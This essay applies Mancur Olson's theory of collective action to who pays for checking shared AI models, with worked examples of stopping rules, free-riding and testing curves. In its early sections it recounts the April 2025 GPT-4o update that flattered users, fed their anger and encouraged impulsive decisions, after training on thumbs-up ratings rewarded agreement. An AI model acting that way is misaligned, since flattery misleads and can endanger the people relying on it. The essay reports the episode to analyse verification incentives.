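# Exploitation of the great by the small in verifying shared AI models

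## What it means for many users to share one AI model and its checking

A shared model is one AI model that many people or organisations use, so a flaw in it can harm all of them. Companies that want AI in their products rarely train their own model, because training a capable one costs too much. Instead, they pay a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for access and build on its model. A bank's help desk, a hospital's note-taking software and a teenager's chatbot may therefore all run on the same model without their users knowing about one another.

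The users of a shared AI model have a common interest in somebody finding its flaws, but finding flaws takes paid work. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that when a group has a common interest, the member with the most at stake tends to pay while the rest pay little or nothing. He called this the "exploitation of the great by the small", a phrase that also appears in *collective action* (2008), his entry in a dictionary of economics. Whether the theory fits AI depends on what a model's users share and which kinds of checking they share.

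### How one flaw reaches every user

A language model consists of billions of numbers, its weights, which the developer sets during training. Every customer gets the same weights. The developer usually runs the model on servers it controls and puts the same standing instructions (the system prompt) before whatever each user of a product types. A flaw that training has put into the weights will therefore affect both a law office in Lisbon and a school in Toronto. Ordinary software spreads its bugs in much the same way, but a programmer can often find a bug by reading the code. Nobody can yet find a model's flaws by reading its weights, so people mostly find them by trying the model out.

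According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and a fault in one model can affect every application that depends on it. Switching to a competitor may not help much, since separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and may share some weaknesses.

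A clear example is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI began releasing on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished releasing the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time and a single default personality, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked good alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had previously limited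 the flattery.

By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which removed much of the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. People who used ChatGPT that week got both the flaw and the fix without doing anything themselves.

### What checking consists of

OpenAI had checked the update before release, and the checks it described are the common ones. Test sets, or benchmarks, are fixed collections of questions and tasks with a scoring rule, which let a developer compare a new version with the old one on mathematics, coding or conversation. In expert review, people who know the model or the subject spend hours talking to it and judge its responses. In red-teaming, a group of people or a program deliberately tries to make the model fail. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small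 number of users get the new version and the developer compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's.

In April 2025, a new version of OpenAI's model did well on the test sets, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and later called that the wrong decision. This is the company's own account, but it is detailed and unflattering, and the lesson is believable: a test set finds the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to write questions about. More checking, of more kinds, lowers users' expected loss but never brings it to zero.

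Checking may also stay expensive while other work with AI gets cheaper. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the cost of automating a task as falling with computing power, while the cost of verifying the result is tied to human time. They add that using AI to verify AI breeds false confidence, because the AI doing the checking shares blind spots with the AI being checked. They may overstate the need for human time, since programs already run most test sets with little help, but writing the questions depends more on people. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) found that professionals hired for AI training and evaluation on the platform micro1 earned more per hour there than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points larger for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This is only one platform, but the result fits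 the idea that few people can still find a strong model's mistakes.

### Which checks are collective goods

A collective good is one that nobody can keep from the rest of a group once somebody provides it for one member. Economists usually look for this property, called non-excludability, and for non-rivalry, which means that one person's benefit takes nothing away from another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* credits this two-part account to Paul Samuelson, who published it in 1954, and gives radio broadcasts, national defence and clean air as standard examples. Olson's definition rests on non-excludability, but non-rivalry also matters here because some AI checks have only one of the two properties.

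When a developer fixes a shared model, every user can benefit, and one person's use of the fix leaves no less for others. For example, when OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o, everyone on ChatGPT got more balanced answers. A published finding has the same two properties, and it is useful even if the developer does nothing, because anyone who reads that a model invents drug dosages can stop asking it about drugs.

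When a solicitor looks up every case that a model has cited in a draft before it goes to court, the work is necessary but protects only one client. Another solicitor with a different draft from the same model has to check its citations separately.

A bank might pay testers to run a model through five thousand loan letters and then keep the results secret. The results are non-rival, since a second bank could use them without reducing what the first bank knows, but the first bank excludes it. Test results that a firm sells to subscribers are also non-rival but excludable. If the bank reports a flaw to the developer in confidence and the developer fixes it, the finding stays secret but the fix becomes a collective good. Bug bounty programmes, in which a developer pays outsiders to report flaws, often work like this.

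Users' complaints can also help check a shared model. In March and April 2026 Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code, its tool for programmers, that worsened the results. It lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Heavy users complained in public; Fortune (2026) mentions cancelled subscriptions and a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce the problems. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company later thanked the people who had sent in reports and reproducible examples, and said that they had made the fixes possible. Nobody outside the company can tell which reports mattered most, but some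 users spent hours on them, and by 20 April the fixes had also reached the many users who had not spent any time reporting problems.

The same episode shows that only people who use the faulty part belong to the group that shares a flaw and benefits from its repair. The fault was in the product around the model, so customers who reached the model directly through Anthropic's programming interface never had it.

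Neither property is guaranteed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes exclusion as a problem of technology, not logic, and a developer could offer the repaired version only to its best-paying customers. Some developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and a repair does not reach those copies until their owners install it.

Test questions are a subtler weak point for non-rivalry. Esposito and Zhang treat a benchmark that serves as a public standard as non-excludable and non-rival, and conclude that private makers will invest too little in it because they capture only part of its value. They also point out that published questions become less useful as they enter training data, because later models answer them from memory and a good score stops meaning much. They recommend publishing the methods and keeping the live questions hidden. *The AI Evaluation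 Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach in a simulated market with six developers and 51 groups of consumers. Hiding the questions narrowed the gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The paper offers the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so the mixed result should not count for much against the remedy. For the question of who pays, the collective good is the test results rather than the questions, which lose some of their usefulness each time they are shared.

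Here, "checking" means paid work to find out where a shared model is wrong or unsafe, with results that reach the other users.

### Stakes, marginal benefit and free-riding

How much checking a group should want depends on what its members stand to lose. A user's stake is their expected loss from the model's flaws if nobody checks it, so a one per cent chance of losing $300,000 makes a stake of $3,000. Stakes vary widely between users of one model, even for the same flaw. Flattery from a chatbot may merely annoy someone planning a holiday but endanger someone in a mental health crisis.

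Suppose three users, A, B and C, share a model and have stakes of $3,000, $1,500 and $500. Checking costs $200 an hour and finds more in the early hours than in the later ones.

| Hour of checking | Loss avoided for A | Loss avoided for B | Loss avoided for C | Loss avoided for all three | Cost of the hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $300 | $150 | $50 | $500 | $200 |
| 2nd | $240 | $120 | $40 | $400 | $200 |
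| 3rd | $180 | $90 | $30 | $300 | $200 |
| 4th | $120 | $60 | $20 | $200 | $200 |
| 5th | $60 | $30 | $10 | $100 | $200 |

Marginal benefit is the loss avoided by one more hour of checking. The marginal benefit of the third hour is $180 for A and $300 for the three users together. The social optimum is the amount of checking at which the marginal benefit to all users together equals the cost of one more hour. Here the optimum is four hours, because the fourth hour saves the group $200 and costs $200, while a fifth would cost $200 and save $100. Using only A's column gives a different amount of checking, and Olson's argument starts from that difference.

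In this definition, "social" covers only the users. Some flaws hurt people who never used the model, such as the victims of fake intimate images, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists such harms as one reason companies invest too little in safety. When these harms are large, the right amount of checking is more than would be best for the users alone.

Free-riding means using the results of checking without paying for any of it. If A pays for the first hour, B gains $150 and C gains $50 without spending anything. Neither has cheated, and each would lose money by buying even the first hour alone. David Hume described the difficulty around 1740 using the example of draining a meadow. Two neighbours can agree to do it, because each sees that the project fails if he drops out, but a thousand people will hardly manage, since each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense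 to the others.

### An example with one large user and sixty small ones

Three users and five hours are too few to show how much difference a large user makes, so the next example is larger. Its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Sixty-one users share a model and have $10 million at stake in total. One large user has $4 million at stake, and sixty small users have $100,000 each. Checking costs $200 an hour, no matter who pays.

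After Q hours of checking, the share of the expected loss that remains is

$$\exp(-0.002\,Q).$$

Each hour of checking removes about 0.2 per cent of the remaining expected loss, so about 82 per cent is left after 100 hours. The loss halves about every 347 hours. After about 694 hours, the large user's expected loss has fallen from $4 million to $1 million and each small user's from $100,000 to $25,000.

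The formula captures the idea that checkers find the easy flaws first and never quite finish, but it makes the search smoother than any real one. OpenAI's testers could have spent many more hours on their existing test sets in April 2025 without learning anything about sycophancy, while one well-chosen question might have revealed it in an afternoon. The example also assumes that every result reaches all sixty-one users and lowers their losses in the same proportion, and that an hour of checking finds as much whoever pays for it. Real users differ in what an hour finds, since a hospital's testers and a games studio's will look for different things.

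Together, the sixty small users have more at stake than the large one, $6 million against $4 million, but none has more than 1% of the total.

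## Olson's argument that the largest member pays and stops too early

Olson assumes that each member of a group acts in its own interest. In the three-user example, A buys two hours of checking and stops, because a third would save it less than the $200 it costs. B and C buy nothing, and the group ends up two hours short of its optimum. Olson generalizes this pattern with a little calculus in the first chapter of *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

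### How much a member buys

Olson illustrates this with property owners who lobby for a tax rebate. Let S be the total value of their property and T the rebate per dollar of value, so the group gains S times T. Each owner gets a fraction F of that gain, which is larger for the owner of a vast estate than for the owner of a cottage. With a shared AI model, S is the users' total stake, T is the share of the expected loss that checking has removed, and F is one user's stake divided by S. The dominant user is the one with the largest stake. In the example with sixty-one users, S is $10 million, and F is 0.4 for the dominant user and 0.01 for each of the others.

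The cost of checking, C, rises with T. Olson expects the first unit of a collective good to be expensive, because a group may have to set up an organisation before it gets anything, and he expects costs to climb again once the group asks for a lot. In the sixty-one-user example there is no expensive start, and the cost climbs only because the remaining flaws get harder to find. In dollars, removing a share T of the expected loss costs

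$$C(T) = -100{,}000\,\ln(1-T).$$

Each halving of the expected loss therefore costs about $69,000.

A user acting alone pays the whole cost and gets only its own fraction of the gain. If V is the group gain, S times T, the user's net advantage is

$$A = F\,V - C(T).$$

The advantage is largest where a little more T adds as much to the user's gain as to its cost:

$$F\,\frac{dV}{dT} = \frac{dC}{dT}.$$

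This is Olson's stopping rule. A member stops buying when its fraction of the group's marginal gain equals the marginal cost. (The rule picks out a maximum only if marginal cost is rising, as it is here.)

For the dominant user, the left side is $4 million and the right side is $100,000 divided by 1 − T. The two are equal when T is 0.975, which takes about 1,844 hours of checking and costs about $369,000. The last hour is worth $200 to the dominant user and $500 to all sixty-one users together. A member with share F always stops when the next hour's value to the group is 1/F times its cost. The number of hours the group loses this way depends on how quickly checkers run out of flaws to find.

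F matters less to the rule than it seems to, since F times S is just the user's own stake. Olson concedes in a footnote that he could have made the same point from the member's own costs and benefits. He included the group because group size was his subject. If a thousand more small users sign up for the model, the dominant user's F falls, but that user still buys 1,844 hours, while the best amount for the group grows.

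Summaries of Olson can easily lose the distinction between the fraction F and the protection each user gets from a repair. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), which applies his argument to people who verify AI output, explains free-riding by saying that each member's share of the good shrinks as the group grows. F does shrink, but each user's protection does not, because the repair is non-rival.

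### Whether anyone pays at all

The stopping rule gives the amount a user buys if it buys anything. Olson cared more about whether it buys anything, which depends on totals. A user will pay if its whole gain at the stopping point exceeds the whole cost, so F times V must be greater than C, or

$$F > \frac{C}{V}.$$

The dominant user easily passes Olson's test, because its 1,844 hours cost about 4 per cent of what the group gains from them and its share of that gain, F, is 40 per cent. A small user narrowly fails. Its first hour would cost $200 and save it $199.80, and every later hour would save it less, so it would buy no hours even if the dominant user did not exist.

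An upfront cost can change whether a user should verify a model at all without changing how many hours it should buy under the stopping rule. Under that rule, a user with $150,000 at stake and no larger user to rely on would buy about 203 hours and end up roughly $9,500 better off. If it must first spend $10,000 on getting access to the model and building its tests, the rule still gives 203 hours, because that spending doesn't affect whether the next hour is worthwhile. But the $10,000 is more than the user would gain, so it is better off buying none. Such costs are common in AI. Esposito and Zhang include validation, infrastructure and checks for leaked questions in the cost of making a benchmark, along with the experts' time.

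Comparing total benefit with total cost can also be a very weak test of a checking budget. Compared with buying no checking, the dominant user would gain from buying any amount up to about 20,000 hours, more than ten times what it actually buys. So if a large bank shows that its testing budget is worth the money, that is almost no evidence about whether the budget is the right size.

Olson calls a group privileged when at least one member gains enough to pay for some of the good alone. The sixty-one users are a privileged group only because of the dominant user. Without that user, the other sixty would still have $6 million at stake, but nobody would check the model. Olson divides groups that are not privileged into intermediate and latent ones. In an intermediate group, no member would pay alone, but there are few enough members for each to notice whether the others contribute, so they may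 reach an agreement. In a latent group, nobody notices whether others contribute, and nobody pays unless something outside the good itself rewards or compels them. Whether members notice depends on what they know about each other as well as on how many there are. Sixty customers who have never heard of one another are probably a latent group, but they might become an intermediate one if the developer published a list of who had paid for checks.

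Catalini and colleagues model the latent case in its purest form, treating the firms that deploy AI as a continuum of infinitely many, infinitely small firms. In the limiting case, verification effort falls to zero. This follows from the set-up, because no firm has a noticeable share of anything, so we can infer little from the result about an AI model where one customer has a 40 per cent share.

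Olson doubted that large groups would often be privileged. He imagined a few people with a collective good so cheap that any one of them would gladly pay for all of it, and then millions of others joining without raising the cost. One person would still pay, he wrote, but he called the case "logically conceivable, but surely empirically trivial". The case looks ordinary for shared AI models. Finding a flaw in ChatGPT costs the same whether the model has 500 users or 500 million, so a large customer's reason to look for it does not weaken as more people use the model. Olson also expected the amount provided to be a tiny fraction of the best amount. That is right if the largest stake is a tiny share of the total, but much too pessimistic if it is 40 per cent.

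Even in a privileged group, Olson only presumes that somebody will pay. If several members would each gain from paying alone, each may hold back because it believes another will pay. He thought it unlikely that they would all make this mistake forever. This is only a little reassuring for AI, because a version of a model may be in use for just a few months, and a delay of some weeks would leave its users exposed for much of that time.

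### Why the purchases do not add up

Whatever one member buys for itself goes automatically to everyone else, so the others start from that amount rather than from zero. Olson therefore rejects the idea that the members will together buy the best amount for the group, each paying in proportion to its gain, if each buys until F times the group's marginal gain equals the marginal cost. The idea seems plausible because the members' fractions F add up to one.

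Suppose one of the other users had $1 million at stake instead of $100,000. On its own, it would buy about 1,151 hours of checking. But once the dominant user has bought 1,844 hours, another hour would save the smaller user only $50, so the smaller user buys none. The group gets 1,844 hours, which is the most that any single member wants, not the sum of what they all want. If the smaller user goes first and buys its 1,151 hours, the dominant user buys the rest, and the smaller user learns that it could have saved its money. It then has good reason to wait when the next version of the model needs checking.

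The member with the largest F therefore pays for everything, at least in this simple version, which leaves out income effects. In *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, Richard Zeckhauser (2015) explains that a player twice as big gains twice as much from one more unit of the good, other things being equal. AI users often differ in more than size. A games company with a million players may lose less from a model's fabrications than a hospital with a few thousand patients, in which case the hospital is the dominant user.

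Olson also claims that groups with unequal members come closer to the best amount than groups with equal ones. If the same $10 million were divided evenly among the sixty-one users, each would have about $164,000 at stake. The best amount for the group would not change, because it depends on the total. But no user would want more than about 247 hours of checking, against 1,844 when one user held $4 million. A user that paid for all 247 hours would come out only about $14,500 ahead, so a start-up cost of $20,000 would be enough to stop the checking altogether. Inequality therefore makes the burden lopsided, but it also leads to most of the checking. Olson found that any group can reach the best amount if its members share the cost of each further unit in proportion to what they gain from it, but users who choose separately have no reason to do this.

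### What the argument assumes

The derivation rests on four empirical premises, any of which may be false for a particular model and its users.

Olson's first premise is that it is impractical to exclude anyone in the group from the good. A good can meet this condition for one group and not for another. His example is a parade, which is a collective good for people whose windows overlook the route and a private good for people who must buy a seat in the stands. If the dominant user keeps its findings secret, like the bank with the loan letters, nobody free-rides on its work and the argument does not apply.

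In Olson's argument, contributions are also interchangeable, so an hour of testing by a bank helps a school as much as an hour of the school's own testing. This is plausible when the testing looks for a flaw like flattery, but doubtful when it looks for mistakes about local mortgage law.

Members must also choose independently, taking what the others do as given. Olson thought this described what he called inclusive groups reasonably well, where a newcomer takes nothing away from existing members. It describes firms in a market badly, because they watch each other and fight over a limited number of sales. He pointed out that the same firms can be an inclusive group for one purpose but not for another. Two rival banks that use the same model both gain when the developer repairs it, but each might gain more if it knew about the flaw and its rival did not, which would give it a reason to keep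 quiet.

The fourth premise is that members compare money costs with money gains. This fits a company that would lose sales or pay damages, but it fits a hospital less well because part of the loss is injury to patients. The comparison also requires users to know their stakes, and many cannot. Dave and colleagues write that consumers cannot assess a model's capabilities directly, so they rely on benchmark scores instead. A user that underestimates its stake will stop even earlier than Olson's rule implies.

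Olson and Zeckhauser later applied the argument to military alliances. In *A simple and untraditional analysis of western alliance burden-sharing*, the political scientist Mark Boyer (1990) identified four assumptions in that version: the good is purely public, allies do not consult each other, there is only one good, and allies are equally efficient at producing it. He observed that researchers had focused far more on the first assumption than on the other three. For shared AI models, the other three look at least as doubtful as the first.

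### Why the dominant user cannot threaten the others

Olson argued in a footnote that bargaining does not give the dominant user the upper hand, even though everyone depends on its checking. It can only threaten to check less unless the others check more, and carrying out that threat would hurt the dominant user most, because its F is the largest.

Suppose the dominant user threatens to stop checking at 1,000 hours instead of 1,844. This would save it about $169,000 in checking costs but raise its expected loss by about $441,000, so no small user has reason to believe the threat. Each small user's expected loss would rise by only about $11,000, which is also the most any of them would pay to avert it. The dominant user would have to negotiate with sixty small users for sums of that size, and if it threatened them all at once, each would hope that the others would pay.

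Olson admitted that real bargaining is more complicated. A customer that deals with the same people every year might accept one bad year to make its next threat believable. Zeckhauser thinks the biggest player can also sometimes get small partners to pay more by appealing to fairness, especially when the sums are small. Threats and appeals both require knowing whom to address. Allied governments know each other well, but a company that builds on OpenAI's or Anthropic's model usually has no list of the other customers, which only the developer has.

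### Whether "exploitation" is the right word

In another footnote, Olson calls the moral overtones of "exploitation" unfortunate and says that no general moral conclusion can follow from a purely logical analysis. He kept the word because people commonly use it for a disproportion between what different members gain and what they give up. The word fits the example in that sense, because the dominant user pays all of the cost and gets 40 per cent of the benefit.

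The ordinary sense of exploitation is stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* defines exploiting people as taking unfair advantage of them. The dominant user ends up about $3.5 million better off than it would be with no checking, but this does not settle whether it is exploited, because it is an open question in philosophy whether exploitation has to harm its victim. Sweatshop workers may be better off than they would be without the job, and many people still think the owner exploits them.

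A better reason to reject the charge of exploitation is that the small users take nothing from the dominant user. If all sixty left, it would buy the same 1,844 hours, pay the same $369,000 and face the same remaining risk. The small users also don't pressure or mislead it, and they aren't avoiding a purchase that would make sense for them.

The charge of exploitation is stronger when a small user could help with almost no effort. Someone who notices that a shared model invents drug dosages, and could report it to the developer in two minutes, has less excuse for leaving a hospital's paid testers to find the problem.

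## How far below the social optimum one large checker stops

The dominant user among the sixty-one users buys 1,844 hours of checking, and the group would do best with more. After Q hours, one further hour saves a user with a stake of v dollars

$$0.002\,v\,\exp(-0.002\,Q)$$

dollars. For the dominant user, this has dropped to the $200 cost of the hour when Q is ln(40)/0.002, or 1,844. For the social optimum, the whole group's $10 million takes the place of v. Then exp(−0.002Q) has to fall to 1/100, and Q is ln(100)/0.002, or 2,303.

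### Hours, remaining loss and net value

The dominant user stops checking after 1,844 hours, which is 80 per cent of the optimum. The gap looks much worse when measured by remaining loss. The sixty-one users together still expect to lose $250,000, two and a half times the $100,000 expected at the optimum.

The missing 458 hours of checking would cost about $91,600 and prevent $150,000 in losses across the group, so the group forgoes about $58,400 in net value when the dominant user stops early. The dominant user still has good reason to stop, because it would receive only $60,000 of that benefit, while the small users would receive the other $90,000.

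The gap in net value is tiny. The group ends up $9.38 million better off than it would be with no checking, compared with $9.44 million at the optimum. Stopping at this point therefore means 20 per cent fewer hours of checking than the optimum, 150 per cent more loss and 0.6 per cent less net gain. Whether a model's users check it "far too little" depends on which of these measures is used.

### How the gap depends on the stake share

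None of this is special to a 40 per cent share. Write S for the total stake, s for the largest user's share of it, c for the cost of an hour and k for the 0.002. The largest user stops when exp(−kQ) equals c/(ksS), and the optimum comes when it equals c/(kS). Subtracting one number of hours from the other gives the shortfall:

$$Q^{*}-Q_{s}=\frac{\ln(1/s)}{k}.$$

At the optimum, the remaining loss is c/k, or $100,000. When the largest user stops, it is 1/s times that amount. The waste is the extra loss minus the cost of the hours that nobody bought:

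$$\text{waste}=\frac{c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{s}-1-\ln\frac{1}{s}\right).$$

None of these results depends on the total stake S. If the users had $100 million at stake and the largest still held 40 per cent, the largest user and the group would each want 1,151 more hours, so the gap would stay at 458 hours and the waste at $58,400. On this curve, halving the expected loss costs $69,000 whether the loss is large or small, so each wants checking to continue until its own expected loss falls to a level set by c and k.

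The hourly price of checking affects the dollar amounts but not the shortfall in hours. If better tools cut the price to $20, the largest user would still stop 458 hours early, but the remaining loss and the waste would both be a tenth as large.

The table keeps the total at $10 million and changes only the largest user's share. Its last column is about start-up costs.

| Largest user's share | Hours it buys | Remaining loss | Net waste | Start-up cost above which it buys nothing |
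|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,191 | $125,000 | $2,700 | $7.46 million |
| 40% | 1,844 | $250,000 | $58,400 | $3.53 million |
| 20% | 1,498 | $500,000 | $239,000 | $1.60 million |
| 10% | 1,151 | $1 million | $670,000 | $670,000 |
| 5% | 805 | $2 million | $1.60 million | $239,000 |
| 1% | 0 | $10 million | $9.44 million | $0 |

Olson wrote that the shortfall becomes more serious as the largest member's fraction gets smaller. On this curve, halving the largest user's share cuts the hours it buys by 347 and doubles the remaining loss. The waste grows faster than the shortfall in hours, because each additional unbought hour is worth more than the one before. A largest user with 5 per cent still buys 805 hours, about a third of the optimum, but leaves $2 million of expected loss and wastes about a sixth of what the group could have gained.

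The bottom row shows a hundred users with $100,000 each. Like the sixty small users, none of them would buy even the first hour of checking, so the whole $10 million remains at stake. A user with less than $100,000 at stake would want no checking even if it were the largest in the group.

### When a start-up cost ends the checking

A start-up cost affects only whether a user checks at all. The 40 per cent user gains about $3.53 million from checking, so it would pay any start-up cost below that. The 5 per cent user gains only about $239,000.

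Suppose the start-up cost is $300,000. The 40 per cent user pays it and checks as before. The 5 per cent user would lose $61,000 by checking, so it does nothing, and the group's expected loss is $10 million instead of $2 million. If that user had checked, the group would have been about $7.5 million better off, even after the start-up cost.

Software companies make similar calculations. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve*, which covers testing with masses of automatically generated inputs, counts a one-time cost for infrastructure, a cost for each run, and a cost for sorting, filing and fixing each bug. The $200 an hour leaves out the cost per bug. For a shared AI model, the developer pays for the repair, but the checker still has to work out what went wrong and write it up. Most of that work comes early, when finds are frequent.

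### Returns that fall as a power of the hours

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, worked out how much of the argument holds without the exponential curve. He considered a computer system whose reliability depends on several people's total effort. Each person would stop once total effort reached G(c/v), where c is the unit cost of effort, v is the value of a working system to that person, and the function G depends on how quickly further effort stops helping. If effort costs everyone the same, the best total for two people is G(c/(v₁+v₂)). G is larger when c/v is smaller, so people who act separately always do too little, by an amount that depends on G.

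Suppose that the value of the next hour to the group falls as a power of the hours already bought, so that it equals

$$A\,Q^{-1/e}$$

for some constant A. The largest user gets a fraction s of that value and stops when the fraction is worth c. It therefore buys (sA/c) to the power e hours, and the group's optimum is (A/c) to the power e. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{Q_{s}}{Q^{*}}=s^{e}.$$

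The exponent e is the elasticity of hours demanded with respect to the cost per hour, so if an hour becomes 1 per cent cheaper, a user wants about e per cent more hours. A largest user with a 40 per cent share buys 63 per cent of the optimum when e is 0.5, 40 per cent when e is 1 and 16 per cent when e is 2. On the exponential curve the elasticity varies, but it is only 0.2 to 0.3 between 1,844 and 2,303 hours, which is why the gap there looks small.

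The dominant user skips every hour of checking that is worth between $200 and $500 to the group. The more slowly the returns to checking fall, the more hours lie in that range.

To compare the curves in money, choose A so that the optimum is 2,303 hours every time.

| Curve | Hours the 40% user buys | Share of optimum | Extra loss it leaves | Net waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1,844 | 80% | $150,000 | $58,000 |
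| Power, e = 0.5 | 1,456 | 63% | $268,000 | $98,000 |
| Power, e = 1 | 921 | 40% | $422,000 | $146,000 |
| Power, e = 2 | 368 | 16% | $553,000 | $166,000 |

From top to bottom, the shortfall in hours more than quadruples, from 20 to 84 per cent, but the waste less than triples. Each skipped hour wastes at most $300, because it is worth at most $500 to the group and would have cost $200, and most skipped hours waste far less.

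The remaining loss is closer to the optimum where the hours are further from it. When e is 2, the group gets less than a sixth of the best number of hours, but its expected loss is $9.63 million, only 6 per cent more than the $9.08 million at the optimum. Even the optimum removes only about $921,000 of the $10 million, because testing with such slow returns never removes much of the loss for the money. On the exponential curve, the group gets four fifths of the best number of hours but is left with two and a half times the loss at the optimum.

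The possible gain from checking is also smaller, so the dominant user's 368 hours bring the group only 64 per cent of it. The dominant user gains about $74,000 from those hours, so any start-up cost above that would stop the checking. On the exponential curve, the start-up cost would have to exceed $3.53 million to do so.

A power curve's own flaw is that it overvalues the first hours of checking. When e is 1 or less, it makes them infinitely valuable, so it can only describe later hours. This matters for the hundred equal users, because on a power curve with e equal to 2, one of them would buy about 14 minutes of checking, while on the exponential curve they would buy none. Any significant start-up cost would eliminate those 14 minutes.

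### How fast real testers run out of flaws

The exponential curve applies when all flaws are equally easy to find. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, simulated a program with twenty bugs that users were equally likely to run into. They calculated that the next user's chance of meeting an unreported bug was 28 per cent after 25 reports, 7.7 per cent after 50 and 0.6 per cent after 100, so each report removed about 5 per cent of the remaining chance. Goel and Okumoto's classic model of software failures has the same shape.

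Some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose that half of the expected loss comes from flaws that testers find at a rate of 2 per cent an hour, and the other half from flaws they find at 0.02 per cent an hour. After 200 hours, testers would have removed 98 per cent of the easy half and 4 per cent of the hard half. The total expected loss would have fallen quickly at first and then hardly at all, a pattern that a single exponential curve cannot fit.

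Software security has the best data on this. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) model the rate at which testers find new vulnerabilities as proportional to t^(−α), where t is the time already spent searching. If every flaw harms users equally, the value of an hour of testing is proportional to that rate, and e is 1/α.

For fuzzing, the kind of testing Microsoft's sums cover, Lohn and Jackson put α between 2 and 4. Those figures come from a data set that Zhao and Liu (2016) built in *Empirical analysis and modeling of black-box mutational fuzzing* from 60,000 runs on Linux programs, with 4,000 crashes and 363 distinct bugs. In that range, a 40 per cent user would buy 63 to 80 per cent of the best amount. For people who hunt bugs for rewards, Lohn and Jackson put α at about 0.4, which makes e about 2.5, and the same user would buy only 10 per cent.

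The 0.4 comes from *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016), which tracked the rewards paid by 35 bug bounty programmes on the platform HackerOne. The figure is an average over very different programmes. Twitter's found bugs at an almost constant rate, while discoveries in the programme run by the Russian social network VKontakte peaked months after its launch.

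The 0.4 figure is also based on finds per week rather than per hour of work. Researchers tend to leave for newly launched programmes, where the easy bugs are, so an older programme probably gets fewer hours each week. If so, the yield per hour fell even more slowly than 0.4 implies.

The slow decline in the rate of finding new bugs, however, applies to a crowd. Maillart and colleagues found that each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of bugs in a given programme, and that the total found grew faster than the number of researchers. A bank that has the same six people check the same model every month will run out of ideas sooner than a crowd would.

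An old rule of thumb from software testing falls between these extremes. It holds that the chance of finding another bug falls as 1/t, which makes e equal to 1. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which the amount of code a fuzzer had reached tended to grow logarithmically, and a logarithm's rate of increase falls as 1/t. It also cites evidence that the number of bugs found rises in proportion to the amount of code reached. Under this rule, the 40 per cent user does 40 per cent of the socially optimal amount of checking.

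There is much less evidence for AI models. The closest thing to a measured curve is in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, by Li, Hays and colleagues (2026). They took 4,961 real sessions of people working with AI coding agents and used a language model to sort the roughly 740 failures into 538 kinds. When they drew sessions at random, the chance that the next one would contain a kind of failure not yet seen fell from about 15 per cent to a little under 10 per cent over 3,000 sessions.

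That decline is slow. If an expert needed ten minutes to read a session, 3,000 sessions would take 500 hours, which in the example with sixty-one users removes 63 per cent of the expected loss. In Li and colleagues' sample, unseen failures fell by only about a third. Part of that decline arose because they drew from a fixed pool with replacement, so a repeated session could not count as new. But the result also depends on how finely the language model sorted the failures, and with 538 kinds among 740 failures, most were bound to look new.

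Red-teaming results also don't show the search ending quickly. *SIRAJ* (2025) reports that an automated attacker trained on only three rounds of attack kept raising its success rate against GPT-5 when given more rounds. This is weak evidence about how many different weaknesses there are, because the success rate can also rise when the attacker gets better at exploiting a single weakness.

The exponential curve, which gives 80 per cent, seems to overstate how close the large user comes to the optimum, because some of an AI model's flaws are much harder to find than others and the one measured curve for AI agents declines slowly. A value of e near 1 seems a reasonable guess for a large organisation that uses both automated tests and expert reviewers, though anything from 0.25 to 2.5 is defensible. Over that range, a user with a 40 per cent share does between 10 and 80 per cent of the optimal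 hours. The waste is less uncertain, at between about $57,000 and $166,000 if the optimum is 2,303 hours.

### What testing data leave open

All of these exponents depend on who does the testing and what they test. *Raise or Check?* (2026) simulated several ways of deciding where to use extra fuzzing sessions, and the number of sessions needed per vulnerability ranged from about 92 to about 180. On the exponential curve, at any stake share, a checker who finds flaws twice as fast halves the shortfall in hours, the remaining loss and the waste. Automated attackers are also changing quickly, and the one in *GPT-Red* (2026) substantially outperformed human red-teamers.

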